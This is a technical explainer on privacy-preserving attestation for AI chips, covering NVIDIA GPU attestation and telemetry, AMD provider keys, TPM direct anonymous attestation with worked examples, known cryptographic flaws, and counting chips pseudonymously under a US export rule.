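# Privacy-preserving attestation of AI chips

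## What an AI chip's attestation reveals today

Attestation lets a computing device prove something about itself to someone who cannot inspect it. The device signs a statement about its identity, its hardware or the software it started with, and a remote party checks it. Cloud computing created most of the demand. Before a company uploads a valuable model or private records to a rented machine, it wants to know that the machine is genuine and runs unaltered firmware. Server processors have offered attestation for years. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run most AI models gained it when NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, built it into its Hopper generation.

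An overseer who wants to enforce rules on AI computing (a regulator, a treaty body or an auditor acting for one) might want proof that a chip runs approved firmware, or that it has not been diverted to a buyer its export terms forbid. The same attestation statements can supply part of that proof, but they usually also identify the individual chip and its exact firmware version. The operator (the company that runs the data centre), its customers and the host state (where the chips are located) may not want to disclose that information. Privacy-preserving attestation aims to show an overseer that a chip complies with a rule without revealing anything else.

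### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. When a chip starts, it hashes each piece of firmware and stores the results, which are called measurements. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how each stage of start-up adds its hash to a protected register, so that later software cannot rewrite the record undetected.

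A measurement conceals very little about a chip's firmware, even though it looks like a random string. The chipmaker publishes the hashes of its releases, and there are not many of them, so anyone with the list can look up which release a chip is running.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a secret private key that produces the signature and a public key that anyone can use to check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, but not who the holder is. Without a chain of certificates, in Gloria Z's words, "all we know is that some key signed the hash". A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device or company. A second certificate can do the same for the key that signed the first, and so on up to a root certificate that the checking party already trusts.

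The prover is the party whose chip produces the claim, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Both rely on the chipmaker, which puts the secret into the chip, signs the credential used to prove the chip is genuine, and publishes the hashes that count as correct.

### One NVIDIA attestation, step by step

NVIDIA's public documents leave out much of what happens inside its chips. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied confidential computing, a mode in which the hardware isolates and encrypts a customer's work so that the machine's operator cannot read it. They reconstructed how this works on a server with H100 GPUs by intercepting calls in the open parts of NVIDIA's software and comparing their observations with the company's patents.

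At the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret called the Device Identity Key into fuses on the chip and signs a Device Identity Certificate for it. The key is unique to the chip and can't be changed. Each time the GPU starts, it derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from the fused secret and measurements of certain firmware. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key. New firmware therefore gives the chip a new attestation key, but the chip can still be tracked over time because the same certificate chain includes the Device Identity Certificate, which doesn't change.

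A verifier first collects five certificates. The attestation certificate and the Device Identity Certificate come from the GPU itself. The other three (provisioner, model and root) come from the driver, the software that controls the GPU. The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one. It checks the signatures one after another and queries an NVIDIA server to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked each certificate.

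Next the verifier requests the attestation report. It sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the signed report must include, so that the prover cannot replay an old report. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component, and a block that gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The GPU signs the whole report with its attestation key. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference files for those two versions and compares the hashes record by record. If any hash differs, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

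This comparison can run locally or on a remote verifier, and NVIDIA's *Command Reference* lists local verification as the default for its attestation tool. The remote verifier is the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, a cloud service that, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to it, runs inside a protected environment that can itself produce an attestation. The service returns signed tokens. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the token format describes one token with the result for the whole request and a separate token with the details for each device.

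The token's entry for each device identifies the individual GPU. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the full list of token fields, the entry gives the hardware model, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot and debugging are on, and whether the measurements matched. It also has a field named ueid, for "Universal Entity Id". Intel (2026), whose own attestation service passes NVIDIA's results on to customers, prints a sample token for two GPUs of the Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper. The two GPUs have the same driver, VBIOS and nonce, but different 48-digit ueids. The chip's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, so in practice the identity never expires. An optional field lists the GPU's physical connections to NVIDIA's switch chips, so a token might still show which GPUs sit together even if the ueid were removed.

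The current token contains "success" or "fail" instead of the 64 hashes, but the version strings reveal most of the same information.

Outsiders can verify less of this than the amount of cryptography suggests, because most of the firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues could not even determine which of two security processors on the chip produces the report, since an NVIDIA talk attributes the job to one and NVIDIA's patents attribute it to the other. They think the difference doesn't matter for security, as both processors are inside the trusted boundary. A more basic problem for an overseer is that matching hashes prove only that the chip runs firmware NVIDIA released, not that the firmware does what a rule requires.

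### Who sees what

An operator can obtain all of this from its own machines. NVIDIA sees much of it through its remote service, whose privacy notice lists IP addresses, the GPU's unique identity and the certificates that identify it. The company keeps this data to run the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting, and promises to delete it when it no longer needs it for those purposes.

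Local verification reduces what NVIDIA learns but doesn't eliminate it. Intel's service can run NVIDIA's verifier locally, but the verifier still depends on NVIDIA for reference files and certificate status. A status query contains the certificate's serial number, so NVIDIA can learn that someone at a particular IP address is checking a particular chip, even if NVIDIA never receives the result.

NVIDIA's documents give an overseer no place in the process at all. It gets what the operator passes on.

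| Item | What it gives away | Does NVIDIA see it? | Does an overseer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device Identity Certificate, ueid | Which individual chip this is | Yes in remote checks; local checks still send a query about the certificate | Only with the device's own token or the raw evidence |
| 64 measurement records | Exact firmware and settings | In remote checks | Only with the raw evidence |
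| Driver and VBIOS versions | The firmware release and its known flaws | In remote checks; a local check downloads the matching reference files | With the device's own token |
| IP address | Roughly where the request came from | Yes | No |
| Overall result | Whether every device passed | In remote checks | With the overall token |
| Fleet telemetry | How hard each machine works, and when | If the operator enrols its machines | Through reports or access that the operator grants |

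An operator could already get a crude kind of privacy by passing on the overall token without the device tokens. The overall token contains the result, the nonce, the issuer and a hash of each device's claims. The overseer would see that eight devices had passed, but no identifier, model or firmware version in the clear. This would be too little for most rules, because the token would not stop the operator from attesting the same eight chips ten times and presenting them as eighty.

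### Fleet Intelligence

Attestation is a single exchange, which NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service turns into continuous monitoring. NVIDIA first announced the service as optional software that customers install themselves, and said its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the service.

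The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server with GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Usage* guide, the agent enrols by exchanging a key from the operator's account for an access token and storing the addresses to which it will send data. It then repeatedly finds the components present, collects readings from them, evaluates their health and exports the results, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture* page.

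For the integrity check, the agent collects a package of evidence from every GPU. NVIDIA's *attestation* (2026) code documentation lists the package's fields as the chip's architecture, certificate, driver version, VBIOS version, nonce and signed evidence. The agent sends the package to the remote attestation service, which compares it with the reference values and returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA runs these checks daily or on demand.

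The telemetry covers much more. NVIDIA (2026) lists GPU power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation and memory; processor, disk and network use; and drivers, network links and containers, the packages in which customers' programs commonly run. The agent can also read the machine's permanent identifier and its network interfaces. The inventory shows GPU serial numbers, which NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention because an early version displayed duplicates. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the operator can change.

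NVIDIA's statement that its chips contain no tracking hardware is compatible with all this, because software on the host does the reporting, not the chip on its own. The software reports only once somebody installs and enrols it, and the operator can unenrol a machine with one command.

Only the integrity check depends on a key inside the chip. The telemetry comes from a program on a computer that the operator controls, so an operator who wanted to deceive NVIDIA could alter the readings before sending them. NVIDIA's *Inventory* guide describes a machine's "compute zone" as a label that the agent passes along, so the reported location is whatever the operator typed at enrolment. (Measuring signal delay is a different approach that does not rely on information from the operator.) Since version 1.5, operators can also request an inventory report digitally signed by NVIDIA. The signature shows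 that NVIDIA issued the report, but does not make the readings in it more reliable.

Support for attestation differs by chip generation. NVIDIA's *Releases* page dates the attestation service's support for the H100, a Hopper chip, to July 2023 and for Blackwell to January 2025. Fleet Intelligence monitors five generations: Ampere, Ada Lovelace, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. But according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide, it supports attestation only for Blackwell and newer chips, and only on machines outside confidential-computing mode. An H100 in confidential mode can therefore attest to a cloud customer while Fleet Intelligence collects only telemetry from it. An overseer who relied on Fleet Intelligence alone would have no cryptographic evidence about any Hopper or Ampere chip.

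### Identity, configuration and activity

People who object to attestation on privacy grounds may want to keep different things private, and a scheme that protects one of those things can leave the others exposed.

An attestation reveals the chip's identity. A lasting identifier lets an observer count an operator's chips, follow a chip from owner to owner, and connect statements made months apart, which cryptographers call linkability. An attestation also reveals the chip's configuration, meaning its firmware and settings. The main reason to hide this is to protect against attacks, since a list of versions shows which flaws have not yet been fixed. Fleet Intelligence has a feature that finds these flaws by checking each machine against NVIDIA's database of known vulnerabilities.

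The GPU's attestation report reveals little about customer activity, which is what tenants care about most. It contains measurements of NVIDIA's firmware and the chip's settings, but no record of the customer's program. A year of utilisation and power readings, by contrast, shows when a tenant's jobs ran and how large they were. Cloud providers using Fleet Intelligence can also see an analysis of GPU faults on their tenants' machines, including whether a fault disrupted a job. In confidential computing, the GPU works with a server processor whose own report contains a hash of the virtual machine that the customer launched, so anyone who already has a copy of that software can recognise it.

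### AMD's provider-issued key

AMD's server processors show that an attestation can omit the chip's identity and keep the rest of its contents. Their SEV-SNP feature isolates a customer's virtual machine from the cloud provider, and the processor can sign a report about that virtual machine. AMD's firmware specification allows either of two keys to sign the report. The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key derives from secrets in the individual processor, and a verifier gets its certificate from AMD by sending the chip's identifier. AMD derives the other key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key, from a seed it keeps for a particular cloud provider. AMD delivers this key in encrypted form, and the provider loads it into its processors. The key's certificate identifies AMD and the provider but not the individual chip.

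Amazon Web Services signs the reports on its SEV-SNP machines with the provider key, according to its user guide. A customer there can confirm that its virtual machine runs on a genuine AMD processor at Amazon without learning which one. Under the specification, however, the report also has a field for the chip's identifier, so it still identifies the chip unless the provider blanks that field with a separate setting.

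This arrangement, like any other that withholds something from a verifier, raises four questions: what it hides and from whom, whom the parties must still trust, what nobody can audit anymore, and how much overhead it adds.

AMD's key hides the chip's identity mainly from the customer. The provider knows which processor serves which customer, and AMD prepares the key for the processors that receive it. The configuration remains visible because the report still contains the firmware versions and the hash of the virtual machine. The customer must still trust AMD, and must now also trust both AMD and the provider to load the key only into processors that should have it.

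An auditor can no longer tell from two reports whether they came from one processor or two. This will rarely matter to a cloud customer, but it would matter a great deal to an overseer trying to count the chips a company owns.

Sharing a signing key among processors adds no computation, since each processor produces an ordinary signature either way, but it weakens security. A provider's processors at the same firmware level all hold the same key, so anyone who extracts it from one of them can forge reports for all. AMD also cannot revoke the key on the compromised processor without revoking it on the others. Such an attack is plausible, as Gu and colleagues cite eight papers since 2022 that found flaws in SEV-SNP, though not all of them concern the signing key.

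### Group signatures and zero-knowledge proofs

A group signature scheme is better than giving every member the same key. Each member has its own secret, and a signature shows only that some member of the group made it.

Suppose a chipmaker enrols a hundred chips, gives each a different signing key, and publishes one public key for the whole group. Chip 37 signs the sentence "my firmware is on the approved list". A verifier with the public key can confirm that one of the hundred chips signed it, but cannot tell which. If chip 37 signs again tomorrow, the verifier cannot tell that the same chip made both signatures. The hundred chips are the anonymity set, and the protection depends on how large and mixed that set is. If it contains only three chips, or a hundred that all belong to one company, the verifier learns nearly everything anyway. In the classic design, an authority also holds a special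 key that can "open" a signature, which means recovering the signer's identity. If a thief extracts chip 37's secret, the issuer may be able to revoke that chip without revoking the other ninety-nine.

Many of these schemes use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The standard illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that look the same to a colour-blind verifier. The prover wants to show that the colours differ without saying which ball is red. The verifier puts both balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. The prover then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, with a one in two chance of being right each time and less than a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers,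 the verifier can be confident that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is which.

With a group signature, a chip proves that it holds a secret the chipmaker has certified, without revealing the secret or the certificate. A prover could use the same technique for configuration, showing that a measurement in a genuine signed report is on a list of approved measurements without revealing the report or the measurement. The overseer would learn that the firmware is acceptable but not which version it is. It would still have to trust the chipmaker for the underlying report, because the proof would not correct any flaws in the fused key, the closed firmware or the published reference values.

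## Direct anonymous attestation in the Trusted Platform Module

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that stores keys and signs measurements of the software a computer started with. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that writes the TPM specification, included direct anonymous attestation (DAA) in version 1.2. DAA is a form of group signature that lets a TPM prove it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is. Hundreds of millions of personal computers have contained a TPM that supports DAA.

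### The Privacy CA

Each TPM has an endorsement key, a key pair that is unique to the chip and shows that the chip is genuine. If the TPM used this key for every attestation, the websites and employers that checked the attestations could link them all to the same chip. Some critics saw the TPM as a threat to privacy for reasons like this.

Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, rejects the simplest remedy, putting the same secret key into every TPM. A shared key would have the same weakness as AMD's provider key, on a larger scale.

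The Trusted Computing Group first chose to use a trusted third party, the privacy certification authority (Privacy CA), which kept a list of the endorsement keys of all valid TPMs. A TPM generated a new key pair and sent the public key to the Privacy CA, using its endorsement key to authenticate the request. The Privacy CA checked the endorsement key against its list and issued a certificate for the new key. The verifier received only the new key and its certificate.

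This design had two weaknesses. The Privacy CA had to take part each time a TPM needed a new key, so it had to be always online yet as secure as an authority that normally works offline. It also knew which TPM held each certificate, so verifiers could identify the TPM in every transaction if the CA colluded with them or its records leaked.

### The 2004 scheme and its successors

Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, replaced the Privacy CA with an issuer that a TPM needs to contact only once. They describe DAA as a group signature that nobody can open to identify the signer. DAA makes up for some of the lost accountability by letting a TPM's user and a verifier agree to make certain signatures linkable through a pseudonym, and by letting verifiers recognise signatures made with a secret extracted from a TPM and published.

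The original scheme used RSA, an older type of public-key cryptography that needs very large numbers. Later designers turned to elliptic curves, which give the same security with much smaller numbers. *A Pairing-Based DAA Scheme Further Reducing TPM Resources* (Brickell and Li, 2010) cut the TPM's work to about a fifth of what a then-recent scheme by Chen required. TPM 2.0 adopted elliptic curves and gave the chip a few general commands that software can use to build several DAA schemes.

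### A pairing-based scheme, step by step

*One TPM to Bind Them All* (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives two schemes for TPM 2.0. The description below covers the simpler one and leaves out, for now, a second secret that the computer itself contributes.

The scheme uses mathematical groups in which anyone can raise an element to a power, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the exponent. Below, capital letters are group elements and small letters are numbers. A pairing is a function $e$ that combines an element of one group with an element of another so that

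$$e(U^a, V^b) = e(U, V)^{ab}.$$

It lets a verifier check that two hidden exponents are equal without learning them. $H$ is a hash function that outputs a group element.

The issuer picks two secret numbers, $x$ and $y$, as its private key. It publishes the public key $X = P^x$ and $Y = P^y$, where $P$ is a fixed, publicly known element.

**Join.** The chip picks a random secret $f$, which never leaves it. The issuer sends a random number $n$, and the chip computes

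$$B = H(0, n), \qquad D = B^f.$$

It sends $D$ to the issuer with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the exponent. It also authenticates itself with its endorsement key, so that the issuer knows $f$ is inside a genuine TPM. In the TPM 1.2 protocol, for instance, the issuer encrypted a random number with the endorsement key, and only the right TPM could decrypt it and send back the correct hash. The issuer then computes

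$$A = B^{1/y}, \qquad C = (A \cdot D)^x.$$

The four elements $(A, B, C, D)$ are the credential. They amount to the issuer's signature on $f$, although the issuer has never seen $f$. Anyone can check them against the public key:

$$e(A, Y) = e(B, P), \qquad e(C, P) = e(A \cdot D, X).$$

The left equation holds because $A^y = B$, and the right one holds because $C = (A \cdot D)^x$. Making a valid credential for a new secret should be infeasible without $x$ and $y$.

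**Sign.** Showing the same credential every time would identify the chip. For each signature, the host (the computer that contains the TPM) therefore picks a fresh random number $r$ and raises all four elements to that power. The results, $A'$, $B'$, $C'$ and $D'$, still satisfy both equations, because both sides of each equation are raised to the power $r$. Linking them to the original credential would require solving the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

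The chip and the verifier also agree on a text, the basename, from which the chip computes its pseudonym:

$$J = H(1, \text{basename}), \qquad K = J^f.$$

Finally, chip and host prove that one and the same $f$ satisfies both $D' = B'^f$ and $K = J^f$. The chip picks a random number $k$, and together they compute $E = B'^k$ and $L = J^k$. They hash these values with the message to get a number $c$, the challenge. The chip answers with $s = k + cf$, and the verifier checks that

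$$B'^s = E \cdot D'^c, \qquad J^s = L \cdot K^c.$$

The random $k$ hides $f$ in the answer. The message is part of the hash, so changing a word of it invalidates the proof.

In a small example, the group consists of the 11 different powers of 2 modulo 23, and the chip has $f = 7$. If the basename "January" hashes to 2, the pseudonym is $2^7 = 128$, which leaves 13 after division by 23. If "February" hashes to 3, the pseudonym is $3^7$, which leaves 2. The chip will always produce 13 for January, but an observer sees nothing that connects 13 with 2. To prove that 13 is correct, the chip might pick $k = 4$, giving $L = 16$. If the challenge is 3, the answer is $4 + 3 \times 7 = 25$, or 3 modulo 11. The verifier checks that $2^3$ and $16 \times 13^3$ both leave 8. Anyone could find the 7 here by trial and error, but that is impractical in real groups, which have around $2^{256}$ elements.

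**Verify.** The verifier checks the two pairing equations and the proof. It also computes $J^{\tilde f}$ for each secret $\tilde f$ on a list of published secrets, and rejects the signature if any result equals $K$. Impostors who share a stolen but unpublished secret all have the same pseudonym under a given basename, so a verifier might suspect a pseudonym that appears too often. *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2008) gives the example of a limit of ten uses a day. An overseer could also use repeated pseudonyms to count chips. To prevent all linking, a TPM can use a random $J$ instead.

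| Party | What it learns when a chip joins | What it learns from a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Which chip joined, and $D$, but not $f$ | Nothing, unless it is also the verifier |
| Host | The credential, but not $f$ | Everything the verifier learns, and which chip signed |
| Verifier | Nothing | The message, the pseudonym, and that some enrolled chip signed |

### Why the chip and the host share the work

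TPMs are slow and have little memory. In this scheme, the chip keeps $f$ and does a few exponentiations but no pairings, while the host stores the credential and randomises it.

The division of work between the TPM and the host also reflects what each can be trusted to do. A compromised host cannot sign on its own because it does not have $f$. But it can destroy the TPM's anonymity, for example by attaching a serial number to the TPM's messages, which all pass through the host. Camenisch notes that the original scheme restores anonymity once the user removes the malicious software.

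Direct anonymous attestation needs an honest issuer for accountability but not for anonymity. In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2015), a signer stays anonymous even if the issuer is an attacker. But a dishonest issuer could give an accomplice a new credential for every signature, so that no two of the accomplice's signatures could be linked. A verifier that relies on pseudonyms therefore has to trust the issuer.

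### Faults and repairs

In the TPM 1.2 scheme, the chip also computed a pseudonym when it joined, using the issuer's basename. In 2008, Smyth and colleagues pointed out that if a verifier used the same basename, the chip would produce the same pseudonym when it signed. The issuer knew which chip had joined under that pseudonym, so the issuer and verifier together could identify the signer. This could happen without deliberate collusion, since a company that registered users and later authenticated them might naturally use one basename for both. The fix was to hash a 0 with the basename when joining and a 1 when signing, which is why those digits appear in the formulas above.

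They also criticised the specification for lacking guidance on how to choose basenames. Two verifiers that use the same basename, or two services run by one company, could link a chip's signatures without its owner expecting it.

Their 2015 paper tested the RSA scheme with ProVerif, a program that searches automatically for attacks on a protocol. They found that an attacker who controlled the issuer, and had already seen signatures from two chips, could use the same basename flaw to tell which of them made a new one. In some circumstances, an eavesdropper could exploit the flaw without help from the issuer or verifier. The repaired protocol passed the same test. But ProVerif treats encryption, hashing and signatures as perfect, so a pass does not rule out attacks on the underlying mathematics or on a particular chip.

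Camenisch and colleagues dealt with more serious problems in TPM 2.0. Its commands let the host submit any group element $G$ and calculate $G^f$ from the chip's responses. An attacker could feed the results back in to build a long series of powers that makes $f$ much easier to find. On the 256-bit curve that TPMs use for DAA, this reduces the security level from 128 bits to 85, which cuts the attacker's work by a factor of roughly nine trillion.

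The same weakness let an attacker who took over a host test whether its chip had made an old signature, by submitting $B'$ from the signature to the chip and checking whether the result matched $D'$. In the repaired design, the chip accepts only a text and hashes it into a group element itself, so the attacker cannot choose the element. Even then, old signatures stay anonymous only if they used no basename, because anyone with access to the chip can request its pseudonym under an old basename and compare it with the one in the signature. Someone who seized a data centre's machines could therefore work out which chip had made each pseudonymous statement.

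The published proof that a host cannot sign without its chip also turned out to be wrong. Xi and colleagues had proposed fixing this by having the chip add its own random number to each signature. But a malicious chip could hide its identity, or parts of its key, in a number that only looked random. Camenisch and colleagues have the chip commit to its number first and then combine it with one chosen by the host, so the chip cannot control the result. They also make the secret $f$ the sum of a number in the chip and a number in the host. Signatures then remain anonymous even if the chip is malicious, as long as the host is honest.

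The Trusted Computing Group had accepted some of these changes by the time the paper appeared and was reviewing the others. Chips did not follow the specification consistently. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka et al., 2024) collected data from 78 TPM firmware versions by six manufacturers. The DAA calculation changed in revisions 1.35 and 1.36 of the specification, but some chips that reported an older revision used a newer calculation. Two firmware versions from Nuvoton, a TPM manufacturer, produced DAA signatures that did not appear valid under any published revision.

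A chip can leak its secret even when the protocol it runs is sound. Anyone who learns $k$ for a single signature can solve $s = k + cf$ for $f$, and partial knowledge of $k$ from many signatures can be enough. *TPM-FAIL* (2019) found that signing time on some TPMs varied slightly with $k$, and reported recovering private keys from this variation. The affected operations included those on the curve used for DAA, and the chips had passed security certification that explicitly covered timing leaks. Svenda and colleagues later measured the same dependence in DAA signing on chips from Intel, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton. Such a leak is particularly damaging under DAA because forgeries made with a stolen secret look like any other member's signatures. Verifiers can reject them only once they have the secret or some other means of revocation.

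### Cost and use

In Svenda and colleagues' measurements, the chip's part of a DAA signature took about 0.07 seconds on one Nuvoton TPM, 0.10 on one from Intel and between 0.21 and 0.22 on one from STMicroelectronics. The host's arithmetic takes additional time, but neither delay would matter for a check that happens once a day.

Evidence that people used the feature is much harder to find. Smyth and colleagues cite an estimate that manufacturers had put TPM 1.2, for which the original scheme was mandatory, into more than 500 million computers. They also cite a claim that owners had turned on only 5% of these chips, and suspect that far fewer were in active use. Users had to enable the TPM themselves, and the Trusted Computing Group acknowledged that this had held it back. These figures are for TPMs in general, and the number that ever sent an anonymous attestation must be smaller still.

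Intel developed a variant of DAA called EPID for its own processors, and the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022) adapts DAA for security keys. *Scrappy* (2023) builds on DAA by putting the time period into the basename, so that a website can limit how often a device makes requests without being able to track it from one period to the next.

TPM support for DAA is declining. Svenda and colleagues found the elliptic-curve version of DAA in 89% of the firmware versions for which they had data, but the specification for PCs no longer requires it. Nuvoton dropped it from its newest firmware. Microsoft's firmware for Pluton, a security processor built into some PC processors, listed the algorithm but not the curve it needs. DAA has been optional since 2021 in the security requirements that laboratories use to certify TPMs, which are published through Common Criteria (2025).

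Quantum computers also threaten the scheme, because a sufficiently powerful one could calculate $f$ from a stored pseudonym and then use it to forge signatures and link old ones. The Trusted Computing Group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026) announces support for two quantum-resistant algorithms, one of them for ordinary attestation keys, but neither is an anonymous signature scheme. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) describes lattice-based DAA, which uses mathematics thought to resist quantum attacks, as a recent line of research.

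### DAA on an AI accelerator

An AI chip could use the same scheme, with the chipmaker as issuer. On an NVIDIA GPU, the Device Identity Key could take the place of the TPM's endorsement key. When a GPU joined, NVIDIA would check its certificate and an ordinary attestation report to confirm that the GPU was genuine and ran firmware with a correct version of DAA, and would then issue the credential. The operator could then send anonymous signatures to an overseer without involving NVIDIA.

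Using DAA would also end the certificate-status queries that even local verifiers now send to NVIDIA. A DAA verifier needs only the issuer's public key and the list of published secrets, which are the same for every chip.

The GPU's security processor would have to protect $f$, generate good random numbers and do arithmetic on a suitable curve without leaking timing information. It would also have to refuse to sign any measurement report that it had not produced itself, much as a TPM approves a message before signing it. The server could store the credential, which is useless without $f$.

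The GPU could derive $f$ from the key in its fuses, as it does its attestation key, so it might not need new storage. Including firmware measurements in the derivation would require the GPU to join again after each firmware update, but without them, a firmware flaw that exposed $f$ would compromise it permanently.

If $f$ is derived in this way, NVIDIA could also calculate it if it kept copies of the identity keys. It could then compute every chip's pseudonym for a given basename and look for a match. Chipmakers sometimes generate keys outside the chip. Svenda and colleagues found signs that Infineon and Nuvoton, which make separate TPM chips, had created endorsement keys elsewhere and then loaded them.

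Splitting the secret, as Camenisch and colleagues propose, would solve this, because a copy of the chip's part is not enough to compute the pseudonym. On an AI server, the operator would supply the other part and has good reason to keep it secret. But the issuer would have to limit each chip to one credential. Otherwise an operator could enrol the same GPU several times, supplying a different part each time, and make it look like several GPUs.

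Whether NVIDIA could add DAA to chips it has already sold depends on details it has not published. The chip's part of the protocol is a small amount of elliptic-curve arithmetic, so a firmware update might be enough for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. But their security processors may have hardware support for only certain curves. NVIDIA would then have to write the arithmetic in software and protect it against timing attacks. Operators would also have to install the update. GPUs older than Hopper could not authenticate themselves when joining, because they have no built-in attestation. The TPM in the same server could not do this for them, because its credential proves only that the TPM is genuine, not which GPUs are installed.

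DAA would hide less from NVIDIA than from the overseer. During the join step, NVIDIA would learn each chip's identity, when it joined and probably the network address it used. NVIDIA could combine this with sales records to see which customers took part and which chips had never joined. It should not be able to match a later signature to a chip if it implements DAA correctly. However, NVIDIA already runs a verification service, so it would be both issuer and verifier, as in the case where the 2008 basename flaw exposed the signer.

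NVIDIA could also undermine the scheme by using a separate issuer key for one customer, or even one chip, because the key needed to verify a signature would then reveal who made it. Operators would need to check that their credentials work with the same public key as everyone else's. Attributes can weaken anonymity more subtly. The other scheme in Camenisch and colleagues' paper lets a credential include facts such as the chip's model or an expiry date, which the signer can choose to reveal. An overseer might want to know the model, but each fact revealed narrows the group of chips that could have signed. The firmware versions in the attestation report narrow it too, because DAA hides the signer but not the message.

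A smuggled GPU keeps its secret and credential, so its signatures remain valid after it crosses a border. The list of published secrets does not help, because nobody has extracted the GPU's secret. NVIDIA could look up the serial number and confirm that the missing chip had joined, but could not tell which of the signatures reaching the overseer came from it.

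## Counting chips without identifying them

Some limits on AI computing depend only on how many chips an operator uses and how fast they are, so an overseer might be able to check compliance without identifying the chips. One such limit is in a US export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in China and certain other places. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across linked ones.

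### From TPP to chips

A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* lists 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each GPU in the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, and puts this at 153% more than an H100. This implies that an H100 performs about 989 trillion per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

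Other published figures are consistent with this. The think tank report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from IFP, says the H100 and the later H200 have the same processing performance. In an earlier rule, from January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) named the H200 as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP.

| GPU | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
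|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | 2,500 | 40,000 | 301 |

760 H100s fill 95 eight-chip servers. Four full GB200 racks stay just under the threshold, and a fifth crosses it. The 16-bit figures could understate the scores of some newer chips, because the export rules use the bit length that gives the highest score, and chipmakers have been adding especially fast 4-bit arithmetic.

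### One pseudonym per chip per month

The pseudonyms in DAA are enough to count chips, because each chip has exactly one for a given basename. In *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices*, Ge and Tate suggest using a server's name combined with the date as the basename, which makes all of a device's signatures to that server on the same day linkable.

For a monthly count, the overseer could announce the basename "Site A, January". Every chip at the site signs a statement under it. The overseer checks each signature, discards any whose pseudonym it has already seen, and adds up the TPP of the rest. In February it announces a new basename, and every chip's pseudonym changes.

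Suppose Site A has three H100s and two GB200 GPUs, and its operator submits eight statements. The pseudonyms below use the same toy arithmetic as the earlier example, and the chip from that example has the pseudonym 13.

| Statement | Pseudonym | Performance class | TPP added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | H100 | 15,800 |
| 2 | 8 | H100 | 15,800 |
| 3 | 13 | H100 | 0 (duplicate) |
| 4 | 16 | GB200 | 40,000 |
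| 5 | 9 | H100 | 15,800 |
| 6 | 6 | GB200 | 40,000 |
| 7 | 16 | GB200 | 0 (duplicate) |
| 8 | 13 | H100 | 0 (duplicate) |

The overseer counts five chips with a total of 127,400 TPP. Without the pseudonyms, it would have counted eight chips with a total of 199,000 TPP. In February the same five chips produce the pseudonyms 2, 4, 13, 12 and 18. The 13 now comes from a different chip. Such a coincidence is likely in a group of 11 elements but practically impossible in the much larger groups used in practice.

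The number of chips alone would not be enough, because five chips could total anywhere from 79,000 TPP (all H100s) to 200,000 TPP (all GB200s). The overseer cannot rely on the operator to identify the models, since an operator near the threshold would gain by reporting its GB200s as H100s. The issuer therefore has to include the performance class in the credential when the chip joins, and the chip has to reveal that class with each count. A class could cover several models of similar speed to enlarge the anonymity set, but the overseer would then have to count every chip at the lowest TPP in its class to be sure of not overstating the total.

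Although the statements are anonymous, the overseer knows whose chips it is counting, because the basename names the site. It also learns how large the fleet is and how it changes. If the total rises by 2,880,000 TPP between January and February, all of it in the GB200 class, the operator has probably installed one more rack. The overseer cannot tell which chip made which statement, or whether the same chips responded in both months.

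### Who chooses the basename

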